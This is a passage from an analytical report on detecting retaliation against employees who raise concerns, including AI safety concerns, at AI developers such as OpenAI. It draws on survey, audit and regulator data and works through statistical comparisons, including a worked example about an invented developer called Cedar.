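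The risk of retaliation also seems to vary with the channel. In ECI data from 2012, 17 per cent of people who first told their supervisor experienced retaliation, compared with 27 per cent of those who first went to higher management and 40 per cent of those who first used a hotline. Hotlines may not be the cause, since people may choose them because the problem involves their boss or because they already expect trouble. But the difference is still a reason for OpenAI, which encourages staff to discuss AI safety concerns in ordinary channels first, to watch carefully what happens to those who use its Integrity Line.

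### Errors in both directions

A survey can overstate retaliation, because an employee may take a busy colleague's silence for punishment, or understate it, because people who fear their employer may not trust the survey. Boudreau, González-Torres and colleagues tested ways of asking employees by phone about harassment. They found that secure designs, which let people plausibly deny a sensitive answer, can uncover harassment that would otherwise go unreported.

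A developer could create that deniability by having software change a random fifth of the "no" answers to "yes" before anyone sees them. A recorded "yes" would then prove nothing about the person who gave it. The developer can still estimate the true share:

true share = (recorded share − q) ÷ (1 − q)

Here q is the share of "no" answers that the software changes to "yes". If q is 20 per cent and 36 per cent of the recorded answers are "yes", the estimate is 20 per cent. Changing answers makes the estimate less precise. With 60 reporters, it could easily be off by three or four people.

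The NHS asks people who have used a guardian, "Would you speak up again?" In 2025/26 guardians received 10,387 responses, about 28 for every 100 cases, and 75.9 per cent were "yes", down from 85.3 per cent in 2019/20. The share answering "no" barely changed, at 2.6 and 2.8 per cent, while "I don't know" rose from 6.5 to 14.3 per cent. The question covers more than retaliation, since people might also hesitate because nothing changed after they spoke up.

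### Why investigators uphold so few complaints

Investigators substantiated 16 per cent of the retaliation reports in NAVEX's 2025 data, and the rate has stayed between 16 and 18 per cent since 2022. This is the lowest rate of the 24 report types and half that for discrimination, the next lowest.

Both kinds of complaint usually depend on motive. Suppose an engineer gets a poor rating two months after reporting a skipped test. The report and the rating are on file, but the manager can point to a missed deadline, and few managers would write down that they were punishing someone for a report.

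Subtle harm is even harder to prove. A manager may have a good explanation for each meeting the engineer was left out of, so investigators who examine these events one at a time could reject every allegation without noticing the pattern. Investigators also can't easily check how a manager treated someone they can't identify, and 31 per cent of retaliation reports are anonymous.

The employer is also investigating itself. HR may have approved the rating the engineer complains about. At OpenAI, investigators usually come from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Legal. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest at the start, but the investigator later discusses the findings with colleagues such as HR and agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. AIWI found it unclear how independent Compliance is from HR, Legal and executives, and found no appeals process for reporters who disagree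 with a result.

Some retaliation complaints are mistaken. If a tenth of all staff receive a poor rating each year, about 6 of every 60 reporters would receive one even if no manager held a report against anyone. Some of those 6 might sincerely believe they had suffered retaliation.

The 16 per cent substantiation rate can't show how often investigators misjudge complaints. If they upheld every valid complaint and no mistaken ones, 16 per cent of complaints would be valid. If they still upheld no mistaken complaints but recognised only a third of the valid ones, about 48 per cent would be valid.

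Regional differences in substantiation rates suggest that the outcome of a retaliation complaint depends partly on how it is investigated. Loveday's article for NAVEX, *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*, gives 2024 rates of 32 per cent in Europe, 28 per cent in Asia-Pacific and 17 per cent in North America. Loveday attributes the gap to differences in how rigorously complaints are investigated and how cultures perceive retaliation. The kinds of complaint may also differ, and the European figure is based on far fewer reports.

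### Complaints to the US labour department

American workers can take some retaliation complaints to the labour department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), so that someone other than the employer decides them. The outcomes still need careful interpretation, because a complaint may end in a settlement or withdrawal instead of a ruling.

Suppose an agency closes 100 retaliation complaints. It upholds 3 and dismisses 55, the parties settle 22, and workers withdraw the other 20. The agency has upheld 3 per cent of all closed complaints, or 5 per cent of those it decided. A quarter of the workers won or settled. None of these figures is the share who suffered retaliation, since an employer may settle a weak claim to avoid legal costs and a worker may withdraw a strong one to take it to court.

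A worker can also lose because the law doesn't cover the report. AIWI notes that, under a US Supreme Court ruling, the anti-retaliation protection in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, doesn't cover people who report only internally. It also warns that existing whistleblower laws may not cover some AI safety concerns, especially outside California. An agency could therefore be correct to reject a complaint even if the employer did punish the worker for reporting.

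AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The percentage alone doesn't support this, because most people who report misconduct do so inside the company first. Internal whistleblowers would therefore make up most of the cases even if reporting externally were equally risky.

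### OpenAI's definition of retaliation

OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action taken because a person used their rights under its policy, or to discourage people from raising concerns in good faith. The definition includes obvious acts, such as demotion, and subtle ones, such as a pattern of deliberately isolating someone. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management".

There is a good case for this exclusion, because reporting a concern shouldn't protect someone from criticism of unrelated poor work. Without it, managers might avoid giving reporters any feedback, and an employee who expected a bad review could file a report to block it. The complaint count would also include many ordinary disputes about performance ratings.

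A manager can easily use performance management to retaliate against an engineer by setting unrealistic targets, recording each failure and beginning a formal improvement plan. In the policy's exclusion, the word "honest" clearly applies to feedback, but it's unclear whether it also applies to performance management. Read literally, the exclusion could cover a plan that a manager started because of the engineer's report, even though that is retaliation under the main definition.

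The effect on the figures depends on when OpenAI applies the exclusion. If someone applies it at intake, a complaint about a bad review may never be counted as a retaliation complaint. If investigators apply it after examining the evidence, the complaint stays in the count and the company has to explain why it rejected it. A board should insist that investigators examine the evidence first, and it should ask how many complaints ended because of the exclusion. Investigators should look for criticism that predates the report and check whether the manager treated other people with similar work the same way.

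For certain kinds of misconduct concern, including harassment and retaliation, OpenAI also says it may contact people 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask whether they need support or have suffered retaliation. The policy's section on reviewing AI safety concerns doesn't mention a similar follow-up, so an engineer who questions a launch may never be asked about retaliation.

A single contact can also miss later retaliation. ECI's earlier research found that the first retaliation occurs within three weeks of a report and further retaliation generally continues for 12 months or longer. If an investigation takes 28 days, OpenAI's contact would come 58 to 73 days after the report. OpenAI could learn of early retaliation at that point, but not of a poor annual review or denied promotion that came later.

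### How twelve cases can produce no upheld complaints

Suppose 60 people at a developer report concerns in a year and 12 of them suffer retaliation. This 20 per cent rate is less than half of ECI's global figure. If one in six of the 12 complains, the company records 2 complaints. If investigators uphold 16 per cent of those, they would uphold an average of 0.32 a year, or about one every three years.

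If each of the 12 people retaliated against each year has the same independent chance of complaining and winning, there is a 72 per cent chance that the company upholds no complaints in a given year, and a 38 per cent chance that it upholds none in three years. A board could hear "no substantiated retaliation" three years running while 36 people suffered it. Benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem, because the 2 complaints, added to the other 60 reports, make up 3.2 per cent of the total, almost exactly NAVEX's median.

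The example probably slightly understates how often investigators uphold valid complaints, because NAVEX's 16 per cent covers mistaken complaints as well as valid ones. But even if investigators upheld 32 per cent of valid complaints, the expected number upheld would be only 0.64 a year.

Complaints can also rise while retaliation falls. The table shows what could happen if the developer persuaded half of those who suffer retaliation to complain.

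| | Now | More people complain | More people complain and retaliation halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters who suffer retaliation | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Share who complain | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Complaints | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Expected number upheld, at 16% | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

In the last column, half as many people are harmed but the company records 50 per cent more complaints. A board that rewarded managers for a low complaint count would prefer the first column. To find out which column is closer to its own company, the board needs to ask reporters directly how they were treated after reporting and check their personnel records.

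### Public claims against AI developers

Some retaliation claims become public through courts, journalists or the people who make them. These claims can reveal details that internal counts leave out, but they can't be used to estimate a rate, because people who go public are unlikely to be typical of everyone who reports a concern. A reader should keep each allegation separate from the company's reply and any finding. AIWI's case collection is a useful starting point for the allegations.

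AIWI describes only one of its six named cases as ending in a legal victory. Lukasz Krupski raised safety concerns at Tesla, which develops self-driving technology, after helping to prevent an incident. According to AIWI, he then faced surveillance and sanctions. He brought two legal cases, won both and received about £10,000, but remains unemployed. Even a successful claim may therefore do little to repair the harm.

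Accounts differ on how Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, left Google. AIWI says that executives blocked publication of research her manager had approved, and that Google pushed her out. Google said at the time that she had resigned. More than 7,000 people signed an open letter about her departure, members of Congress made inquiries and Google changed how it organised its AI ethics work, but none of this establishes why she left.

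Similarly, in OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it parted ways with in autumn 2026, the evidence proves neither retaliation nor OpenAI's claim that the researchers mishandled information.

Of the six people in the named cases, one still works for the company where they raised concerns, and three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability. A developer's board can use public claims like these to test its own records by checking whether each person had reported a concern, whether the company logged a retaliation complaint and who investigated it. A public claim with no matching entry suggests that the internal count is incomplete, though the person may have chosen not to complain internally.

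### Settlements and confidentiality terms

A settlement can keep a retaliation claim out of the public record and the upheld count. The company pays without admitting fault, the investigation may end without a finding, and a confidentiality clause may prevent the complainant from describing what happened. The claim then appears in the figures as a closed case, or not at all if it came through a lawyer and never entered the speak-up system.

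Exit agreements can stop people from making retaliation claims. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. AIWI reports that his refusal put about $2 million of his vested equity at risk, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. According to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, such terms had bound more than 500 former employees for life, and only five had publicly confirmed their release. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was dropping the terms and releasing former staff from them. Kokotajlo's case isn't a retaliation complaint, but an employee under the same terms who had suffered retaliation would have had a strong financial reason not to say so.

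AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out claiming attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, over discussions about reports and investigations. In a lawsuit, such a claim could prevent a former employee from seeing how the company handled their complaint.

A board can ask for the missing figures without asking for names. The company's lawyers should count every retaliation claim from the past three years, including those that arrived as legal letters, and give separate totals for claims settled, rejected, upheld and still open. If the log shows two complaints but the lawyers have settled five, the log is missing at least three. The lawyers should also count the reporters who left under agreements with confidentiality or non-disparagement terms.

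## Tracking reporters' later ratings, pay and departures

Unlike complaints and surveys, personnel records don't depend on people describing how the company treated them. If managers punish people for reporting, reporters as a group should get worse ratings, smaller raises and fewer promotions than similar colleagues, and leave at a higher rate, whether or not anyone complains.

Comparing the two groups may reveal a pattern that nobody would notice in thirty separate files, though it can't establish why one engineer missed a promotion. The comparison also covers a longer period than the check OpenAI may make 30 to 45 days after some investigations close.

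### Setting up the comparison

1. List every named reporter and every witness who helped an investigation. OpenAI prohibits retaliation against both, and against anyone who helps a colleague raise a concern or refuses to take part in misconduct. Note the date of the report and the date, if any, when the person's managers learned about it.
2. Record each person's position before the report, including their last two ratings, level, salary, share grants and promotions, and their access to projects, unreleased models and computing power.
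3. Match each person to about three colleagues with a similar role, level, length of service and earlier rating. The colleagues must have been employed on the date of the report and must not have reported anything themselves.
4. Compare the two groups 6, 12 and 24 months after the report. Six months is long enough to notice a lost project, twelve should include an annual rating, and twenty-four gives time for promotion decisions.
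5. Have someone outside the reporters' management line examine any gaps.

Some of the matched colleagues should come from other teams. If a manager punishes a whole team because one member spoke up, the reporter will look no worse off than their teammates.

Comparing reporters with colleagues who had the same earlier ratings helps avoid mistaking an ordinary drop in ratings for retaliation. Someone with a top rating probably had a good year as well as real ability, so their next rating is likely to be lower. If strong performers report more often, reporters' ratings may drop faster than the company average even if nobody retaliates. Colleagues who had the same top rating should show a similar drop.

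### Whistleblowers at Veterans Affairs

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made a simpler version of this comparison. GAO's *Department of Veterans Affairs* (2018) examined 129 employees of the department who reported misconduct under their own names between 2010 and 2014. They had gone to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that receives disclosures and retaliation complaints from federal staff. GAO looked them up in the department's payroll system:

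| | Whistleblowers | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplined in the year before the disclosure | 2% | 1% |
| Disciplined in the year of the disclosure | 10% | 1% |
| Disciplined in the year after | 8% | 1% |
| Missing from the next year's staff list | 66% | 9% |

Chance can't explain the jump in discipline. Ten per cent of 129 is about 13 people, when the ordinary rate would produce one or two. GAO described whistleblowers as 10 times more likely than their peers to be disciplined within a year of reporting. That figure compares them with the department's staff in general, not with people matched by job or record, and the whistleblowers were already disciplined at twice the usual rate before they reported. Their own rate rose fivefold.

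Department officials offered another explanation, that employees with a history of poor performance or conduct may be more likely to file a disclosure. Few of the 129 had been disciplined the year before, which weakens this explanation, but some may still have filed because they expected discipline. GAO also grouped events by fiscal year, so some of the discipline in the year of the disclosure may have come before the disclosure. A developer can avoid that problem by using exact dates.

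The 66 per cent figure needs more caution because GAO describes it in one place as a share of all 129 whistleblowers and in another as a share of those it could match to the staff list. If the first description is right, GAO may have counted anyone it failed to match as having left. GAO did not establish why people left or were disciplined, and concluded only that retaliation might be occurring.

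The payroll system records only discipline that affects pay or leave. Six whistleblowers told GAO about subtler treatment, such as managers moving them to other locations, isolating them or denying them computer equipment they needed for work. An advocacy group had referred the six to GAO, so they may not be typical. An AI developer could look for similar treatment in its access logs, which should record when an engineer lost access to a model or a computing cluster.

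### Why length of service matters

A later GAO review lacked some of the records needed for matching. *Whistleblowers* (2020) covered the whole federal government, where about 2,800 of 1.9 million employees filed disclosures or retaliation complaints each year from 2014 to 2018. For more than 18 per cent of each year's complaints, GAO couldn't tell whether the employee was on probation, the trial period at the start of a federal job.

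At least 10 per cent of probationary federal employees who filed whistleblower complaints were later fired, according to Government Executive (2020). HSToday reports an estimate by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that probationary and permanent filers were both fired at higher rates than federal employees in general. GAO wanted the Office of Special Counsel to ask everyone who files whether they are on probation. Henry Kerner, the head of that office, replied that this would not allow a direct comparison, because agencies fire probationary employees more often anyway (Nextgov, *Quick Hits*, 2020).

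Kerner's objection is a good reason not to compare probationers with everyone else. Comparing probationers who filed with those who didn't would avoid the problem he raises, and that comparison requires the information GAO wanted.

The same problem could easily arise at a fast-growing AI developer. Suppose 12 per cent of its staff leave each year, but the rate is 25 per cent for people in their first year and 8 per cent for everyone else. If 20 of its 30 reporters are in their first year, the expected number of departures among the 30 is 5.8 (20 × 25% + 10 × 8%). Seven departures would then be unremarkable, although the expected number based on the company-wide rate is only 3.6.

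### Nuclear regulators who disagreed with their own agency

Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, can object formally to its technical decisions. An employee who helped to write or review a draft document can file a "non-concurrence", and anyone who disagrees with an established position can file a "differing professional opinion". These filings resemble AI safety concerns more than most hotline reports do, because they often involve technical judgement and don't require a broken rule. They also go through an internal process, unlike the disclosures in GAO's studies.

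Some filers told the NRC's Office of the Inspector General that their ratings had suffered. For its *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010), the office read the available appraisals for the periods just before and after each known filing. Three filers had received a lower score afterwards, but the auditors found nothing in the appraisals to connect this with the filings.

As with retaliation complaints, the lack of a written link proves little. The number of lower scores is also hard to interpret, because the auditors had no comparison group. They found 20 filings from March 2007 to March 2010. If these came from 20 people, and 15 per cent of NRC staff get a lower score in an ordinary year, the expected number is three lower scores. If only 2 per cent do, the probability of three or more by chance is less than 1 in 100.

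Filers themselves reported much worse outcomes. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a 2013 NRC survey of people who had filed non-concurrences. Of those who responded, 75 per cent said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities and 25 per cent thought they had been passed over for promotion.

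The survey and the audit don't necessarily conflict. The survey covered more years, and people who had a bad experience may have been more likely to respond. A filer who deserved a better rating might also have received the same one as before, which would look like no change in the appraisals. Comparing filers with matched colleagues could detect this harm if the colleagues' ratings rose over the same period. An NRC spokesman gave the counterexample of a division chief who had objected to a staff paper that January and still had his job. But a senior manager's position a few months later is a poor guide to what happens to junior staff.

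The NRC had little data to settle the matter. Its internal study of reprisal, released in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (NRC, 2018), found apparently five reports of reprisal in three years but couldn't establish what had happened in each case. The agency had never used its surveys of all staff to ask whether people had experienced reprisal themselves. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the two filing processes and checked them against the NRC's tracking systems. The systems confirmed concerns about delay but held no data on any of the others. A developer that waits for an accusation before deciding what to record will also have little data to settle it.

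### When seven of thirty reporters leave

Suppose a developer has 30 named reporters in a year and 7 of them (23 per cent) leave within 12 months, compared with 12 per cent of similar colleagues. The reporters left at nearly twice their colleagues' rate, which sounds serious.

If reporters had the same 12 per cent chance of leaving as their colleagues, we would expect 3.6 of the 30 to leave. The binomial distribution, used earlier for substantiation rates, gives about a 6 per cent probability that 7 or more would then leave. The exact 95 per cent interval around the reporters' rate runs from about 10 to 42 per cent, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with a rate more than three times their colleagues'.

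That calculation treats the 12 per cent departure rate as certain. If the developer matched three colleagues to each reporter, the rate might come from 11 departures among 90 people, and it would be uncertain too. Fisher's exact test allows for this by calculating the probability that 18 departures spread at random among 120 people would include 7 or more reporters. This raises the probability to about 12 per cent.

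But a result that could be due to chance doesn't rule out retaliation. Suppose retaliation had doubled reporters' chance of leaving, to 24 per cent. With 30 reporters, at least 8 would have to leave for the result to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, so a single year's data would detect the doubling only about 43 per cent of the time.

Pooling several years of data helps a great deal. The table shows how likely at least this many departures would be by chance if the same pattern continued and colleagues' true departure rate was 12 per cent.

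| Period | Reporters | Departures | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 30 | 7 | 6% |
| Two years | 60 | 14 | 1% |
| Three years | 90 | 21 | 0.2% |

Someone who reports in two years should count only once, or a single unhappy employee could appear as two cases. The developer should also keep its matching rule the same. The board can read the files on all seven departures now, so it shouldn't wait three years to look into them.

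Checking more measures makes a false alarm more likely. A developer that compares ratings, pay, promotions and departures at three dates makes 12 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 46 per cent. The developer should choose one or two main measures in advance, such as departures and rating changes at 12 months, and use the others to decide where to look next.

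It should also interpret ratings and departures together, because only people who stay receive a new rating. If the worst-treated reporters leave before their next review, the ratings of the other 23 may look normal.

### Other reasons reporters might do worse

Even a large, lasting gap could have causes other than retaliation. People already in conflict with their manager may be more likely both to report that manager and to leave. The developer can check for this by looking at two or more ratings from before the report. If reporters' ratings were already falling while their colleagues' were steady, the trouble probably began before the report. If the two groups had similar ratings until the report and then diverged, retaliation becomes more plausible. But some earlier conflicts never affect ratings, and an earlier decline may itself be retaliation for objections the person raised informally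 before filing a report.

Other reporters leave because they are disillusioned. An engineer whose warning about a model is rejected may decide to work somewhere else, even if every manager was polite about it. Comparing reporters according to how the company received their concerns can help to separate this from retaliation:

- reporters whose concerns the company welcomed, for example because they found a fault that everyone wanted fixed
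- reporters whose concerns the company rejected, but who hadn't criticised their own managers
- reporters who criticised their own managers

Departures should be common in the second group too if disillusionment is the main cause, but concentrated in the third if managers are retaliating. Someone who doesn't know which reporters left should sort the cases, because a person who knows could easily assume that anyone who left had been unwelcome.

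With 30 reporters, three groups may be too many. Suppose the developer uses two groups of 15, and 6 of the 7 people who left were in the group that had raised unwelcome concerns. If departures were random, 6 or more would come from that group about 4 per cent of the time. This is fairly good evidence that how the concerns were received mattered, but it doesn't prove that anyone punished the reporters, because people with unwelcome concerns are also more likely to be disillusioned.

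A developer can also compare reporters whose managers knew about the report with those whose managers never found out. Under the NRC's definition, a claim of discrimination for raising a concern must include facts indicating that whoever took the adverse action knew the employee had raised it. If reporters leave just as often when their managers didn't know, retaliation is unlikely to be the main reason. The developer can't be certain who knew, though, because colleagues often guess who made a report.

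A lower rating may also be deserved. A reporter might have missed deadlines, perhaps because the dispute took up their time. Comparing reporters with matched colleagues can't show whether one person's lower rating was deserved, but deserved drops should be about as common in both groups. To judge an individual case, a reviewer could read the work of the reporter and two matched colleagues with the names and ratings removed. If the reviewer thinks all three did equally well but only the reporter received a low rating, the manager should have to explain the rating.

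Exit interviews can fill gaps in the records. An outside interviewer should ask when the person first considered leaving, what changed after the report and whether anyone suggested that they go. Someone who was applying for other jobs before they reported probably didn't leave because of retaliation. Between January 2014 and March 2017, 7 per cent of departing NRC employees who answered its exit survey named fear of reprisal as a factor. The survey covered all leavers, not just those who had filed objections, so it can't show how often filers were pushed out. A developer could ask every leaver about fear of reprisal and compare reporters' answers with those of their matched colleagues.

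Employees who leave may not be frank if they need a reference or still hold shares in the company. Interviewing them again six months later, once they have settled into another job, may produce fuller answers.

### Vesting dates and tender offers

At many AI developers, shares are a large part of employees' pay, so comparing salaries alone can miss most of a loss. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 and receives a yearly share grant worth $400,000. After reporting a concern, the researcher gets a 3 per cent raise but a grant of only $200,000. Total pay has fallen by $191,000 despite the $9,000 raise. The developer should value each grant on the day it was made, so that later changes in the share price don't distort the comparison.

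Shares also affect when people leave. They usually vest, or become the employee's to keep, in stages, and many people wait for the next vesting date before resigning. Employees of a private company may also wait for a tender offer, in which investors or the company buy some of their shares. If a tender offer closes in May and many people leave in June, a comparison six months after each report would miss those departures among people who reported in November but count them among people who reported in January.

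Matching each reporter to colleagues with similar unvested shares and vesting dates reduces this problem. The developer can also compare the groups again after the next tender offer. A reporter who is being treated badly may stay until then for the money, so a low departure rate before the offer would not be reassuring. If the company decides who may take part and how much they may sell, it should compare those decisions too, because being excluded could cost a reporter far more than a poor rating.

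### Reporters missing from the data

A developer can't track reporters whose names it doesn't know. If a developer with 60 reports matched NAVEX's median anonymous share of 55 per cent, it could follow only 27 reporters. Anonymous reporters may have been the most afraid of retaliation, or anonymity may have protected them from it, so it isn't clear whether leaving them out makes the developer look better or worse.

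The developer shouldn't try to identify anonymous reporters. OpenAI says it can't identify them from the Integrity Line's metadata, but it can exchange messages with them through the line. A developer with a similar system could ask its anonymous reporters after 6 and 12 months whether their treatment at work had changed. Someone who has left the company may never log in to see the question, so silence would be hard to interpret. The developer can still track the ratings, pay and departures of named witnesses in anonymous cases.

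The comparison can also miss contractors and employees who raised concerns informally. Another employer usually holds contractors' ratings and pay records, and a manager can let their contracts end without dismissing them. The developer can instead compare how often it renews the contracts of those who reported and those who didn't. Employees who raised a concern only in a chat channel or meeting won't be on the list of reporters, although their managers know who they are. A developer that samples unlogged concerns each year could add those employees to the comparison.

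### Acting on a gap

If reporters have done worse than their colleagues, the reviewer should start with the largest individual differences and find out who made each decision, when, and what they knew. Several cases under one manager are more informative than the same number spread across the company. The reviewer needs authority to recommend a correction, such as restoring a project or reconsidering a rating, without waiting for the reporter to complain.

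Checking a decision before it takes effect is better still. According to the NRC's reprisal study, the agency's guidance to nuclear companies describes reviewing proposed employment actions for signs of retaliation as an effective way to prevent it. The owners of the Salem and Hope Creek nuclear plants told the NRC in 2004 that they had created a board to review proposed discipline, promotions and transfers. The reprisal study also cites a consultants' report that recommends regular contact with the employee during and after an investigation.

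The study proposed a similar advisory panel for the NRC's own staff, though several members of the group that discussed it thought it unnecessary. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* lists seven of the study's nine proposals for action, but not the panel.

In one of the study's examples, a supervisor wants to lower an employee's communication rating because the employee's formal objection was badly written. The panel might advise against the lower rating, or it might suggest justifying it with other pieces of writing. The second suggestion would be fair if the other writing was poor and had already concerned the supervisor. Otherwise, the panel would be helping the supervisor hide retaliation. Managers should therefore have to submit their evidence before they receive any advice, and the panel should keep the original version.

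The developer should also record any corrective action it takes for reporters. GAO (2025) recommended that the whistleblower office at Veterans Affairs consistently collect information on corrective actions taken for whistleblowers during retaliation investigations. The department agreed, but GAO lists the recommendation as open. Without such a record, a board could learn that reporters' ratings had fallen but not whether anyone had corrected them.

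### Keeping the list from exposing people

A list of everyone who has reported a concern or given evidence would help a manager looking for someone to punish. Even figures without names can identify people. When the NRC released its reprisal study, it removed the survey results for staff who had filed formal objections, because there were few of them and some had already been publicly identified.

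Lochbaum (2018) published a leaked copy of one of the pages in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. The percentages suggested that nine people had answered the 2013 survey about differing professional opinions. All the 2016 results were either 0 or 100 per cent, so they may have come from one person. Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the agency had no privacy reason to withhold the page, because it named nobody and the answers were anonymous.

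He was right that the page contained no names, but a small group's results can still reveal individual answers. If a manager knows who the three filers were and that all three responded, a result of 100 per cent reveals what each of them said.

A developer can reduce the risk in several ways:

- An outside firm that reports to an independent board committee should hold the list, not HR or the reporters' managers.
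- HR should send that firm records for all staff, so that the request doesn't reveal who has reported.
- When the reviewer needs individual files, the request should include the matched colleagues' files as well.
- The board should see combined totals, with no breakdown by team if the groups are small.
- The firm should delete the link between names and results after the 24-month comparison and any related investigation or legal case.

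The developer should tell people about the tracking when they report, because a reporter who discovers it later might think the company is watching them for the wrong reasons. In the EU, OpenAI promises not to reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without explicit consent, unless the law requires it. A developer that makes the same promise would need to authorise the outside firm properly or ask each reporter for consent. Some reporters will refuse, and the developer should leave them out of the comparison and tell the board how many refused.

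## A worked reading of one developer's figures

Directors usually see all the speak-up measures on one page, and every figure can improve while the system gets worse. The figures below are for Cedar, an invented AI developer.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Average headcount | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Reports | 40 | 22 |
| Reports per 100 employees | 2.0 | 0.73 |
| AI safety concerns | 12 | 2 |
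| Substantiation rate | 45% (9 of 20) | 60% (6 of 10) |
| Median time to closure | 25 days | 12 days |
| Retaliation complaints | 2 | 0 |

Cedar also knows two facts that are not on the page. Of the 20 people who reported under their own names in year one, 5 (25 per cent) left within a year, compared with 11 per cent of comparable staff. In year two, two AI safety concerns appeared in the press before anyone had logged them.

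### The summary for the board

Cedar's head of compliance could tell the board that reports fell by 45 per cent even though the company grew by half, and that AI safety concerns fell from 12 to 2. Investigators found the allegations at least partly correct in 60 per cent of cases, well above NAVEX's median of 44 per cent, and the typical case closed in 12 days, against a benchmark of 28 days. Nobody complained of retaliation. If a director worried about the low volume, the head of compliance could reply that 0.73 reports per 100 employees is within the range for the middle half of NAVEX's clients, which starts at 0.71.

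All of this is true, but directors reading the summary could easily assume that fewer reports mean fewer problems, faster closure means better service, and no complaints means no retaliation.

### Which changes could be chance

Year two had 60 per cent of the combined headcount (3,000 of 5,000). If staff had reported at the same rate in both years, we would expect about 37 of the 62 reports in year two. The probability of 22 or fewer would then be below 1 in 1,000, so the fall needs an explanation other than chance.

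Hiring can't fully explain the fall in the reporting rate. Even if none of the 1,000 additional employees reported anything, the rate among the other 2,000 would have fallen from 2.0 to 1.1 per 100.

If each AI safety concern was independent, the drop from 12 in year one to 2 in year two is just as striking, and would happen by chance about 1 time in 1,600. But if eight people in year one objected to the same launch, the 12 concerns might cover only five separate problems. If the 2 concerns in year two were about two separate problems, a fall from five to two would happen by chance about 10 per cent of the time, after allowing for headcount. An auditor should therefore count the separate problems before drawing any conclusion from the fall.

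The apparent improvements in substantiation and retaliation are much weaker evidence. If the underlying substantiation rate were still 45 per cent, investigators would substantiate 6 or more of 10 cases about a quarter of the time. The number of substantiated reports fell from 9 to 6. Retaliation complaints made up 5 per cent of reports in year one. At that rate, a year with 22 reports would have no retaliation complaints about one time in three.

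The departures are harder to dismiss, but chance could explain them too. If the 20 reporters left at the same rate as comparable staff, we would expect 2.2 departures, and the probability of 5 or more would be about 6 per cent. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the reporters' departure rate is 9 to 49 per cent.

### The worrying reading

Suppose that in year one several engineers objected to a launch and Cedar went ahead anyway. Their managers then gave them dull projects, and some of them left. Colleagues noticed, and in year two people with doubts about a model kept quiet or spoke to journalists. Only people with documents used the hotline, so investigators settled cases quickly and substantiated most of them. Nobody complained of retaliation because few people had reported anything, and those who had suffered it saw no point in complaining to the same company.

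Fear alone would then explain every improvement in the summary, as well as the departures and press stories, which the summary leaves out.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, describe a similar change in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They write that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. Staff could previously raise safety concerns and disagree openly, they say, but now had to guess "where the line is". The researchers asked OpenAI to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

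The writers are parties to the dispute with OpenAI, but if they are right about their colleagues, speak-up figures could easily fail to show the change. Open disagreement between researchers seldom leads to a report, so the count would not fall if it stopped. If staff also stopped using the hotline, the company would have fewer reports and complaints to show its board.

### The innocent reading

Cedar might also have fixed the problems that employees were reporting. Suppose most of the AI safety concerns in year one were about a single rushed launch, and the company then gave researchers a formal say in launch reviews. In year two, researchers could have raised their doubts in those reviews and got answers instead of filing reports. Cedar also moved personnel grievances to a separate HR system, which would lower the count even if employees behaved no differently. If 14 of the 40 reports in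 year one were grievances, excluding them gives a rate of 1.3 per 100 employees for that year, and the fall is 44 per cent instead of 63.

The other changes could have ordinary causes too. Cedar might have hired two more investigators, who closed cases faster. Three of the five departing reporters might have left together to start a company after a tender offer. The press stories might have come from a contractor who didn't know about the hotline, or they might have concerned risks that staff had already debated openly with the executives responsible.

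This reading needs several separate explanations, which counts slightly in favour of the worrying reading, in which fear alone explains the figures. But a company that grows by half in a year does change many things at once.

### Records that would decide between them

Most of the records an auditor needs already exist:

| Record | What would support the worrying reading | What would support the innocent reading |
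|---|---|---|
| Case files from both years | Investigators skipped witnesses, or closed difficult cases for insufficient information | The work is equally thorough in both years |
| Cases closed on the day they arrived | Another department was still investigating | The reporter only had a question, and got an answer |
| Reclassified entries | Someone relabelled safety concerns as technical feedback, or retaliation complaints as performance disputes | Cedar moved grievances under a written rule and kept a count of them |
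| Messages in open channels, and launch-review notes | Critical messages became rarer, or went unanswered | Staff kept objecting, and the decision-makers replied |
| Exit interviews and personnel files of the five leavers | Ratings or projects changed after managers learned of the report | They had planned to leave before they reported |
| Emails and notes on the two press stories | Someone had raised the problem with a manager, who did nothing | The source never worked at Cedar, or the company was already fixing the problem |

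The auditor should read only open channels. Searching private messages for signs of dissent would frighten the people the exercise is meant to protect.

Same-day closures are a good place to start because they take little time to check. Suppose Cedar closed 17 of its 22 reports in year two, including 6 that Compliance passed to HR or security and marked closed on arrival. The auditor finds that those departments took between 20 and 75 days to finish the six cases. The other 5 reports are still open, each after more than 40 days. The median depends on how the auditor treats these cases:

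| Calculation for year two | Median time to closure |
|---|---|
| As the board saw it | 12 days |
| Without the six same-day closures | 27 days |
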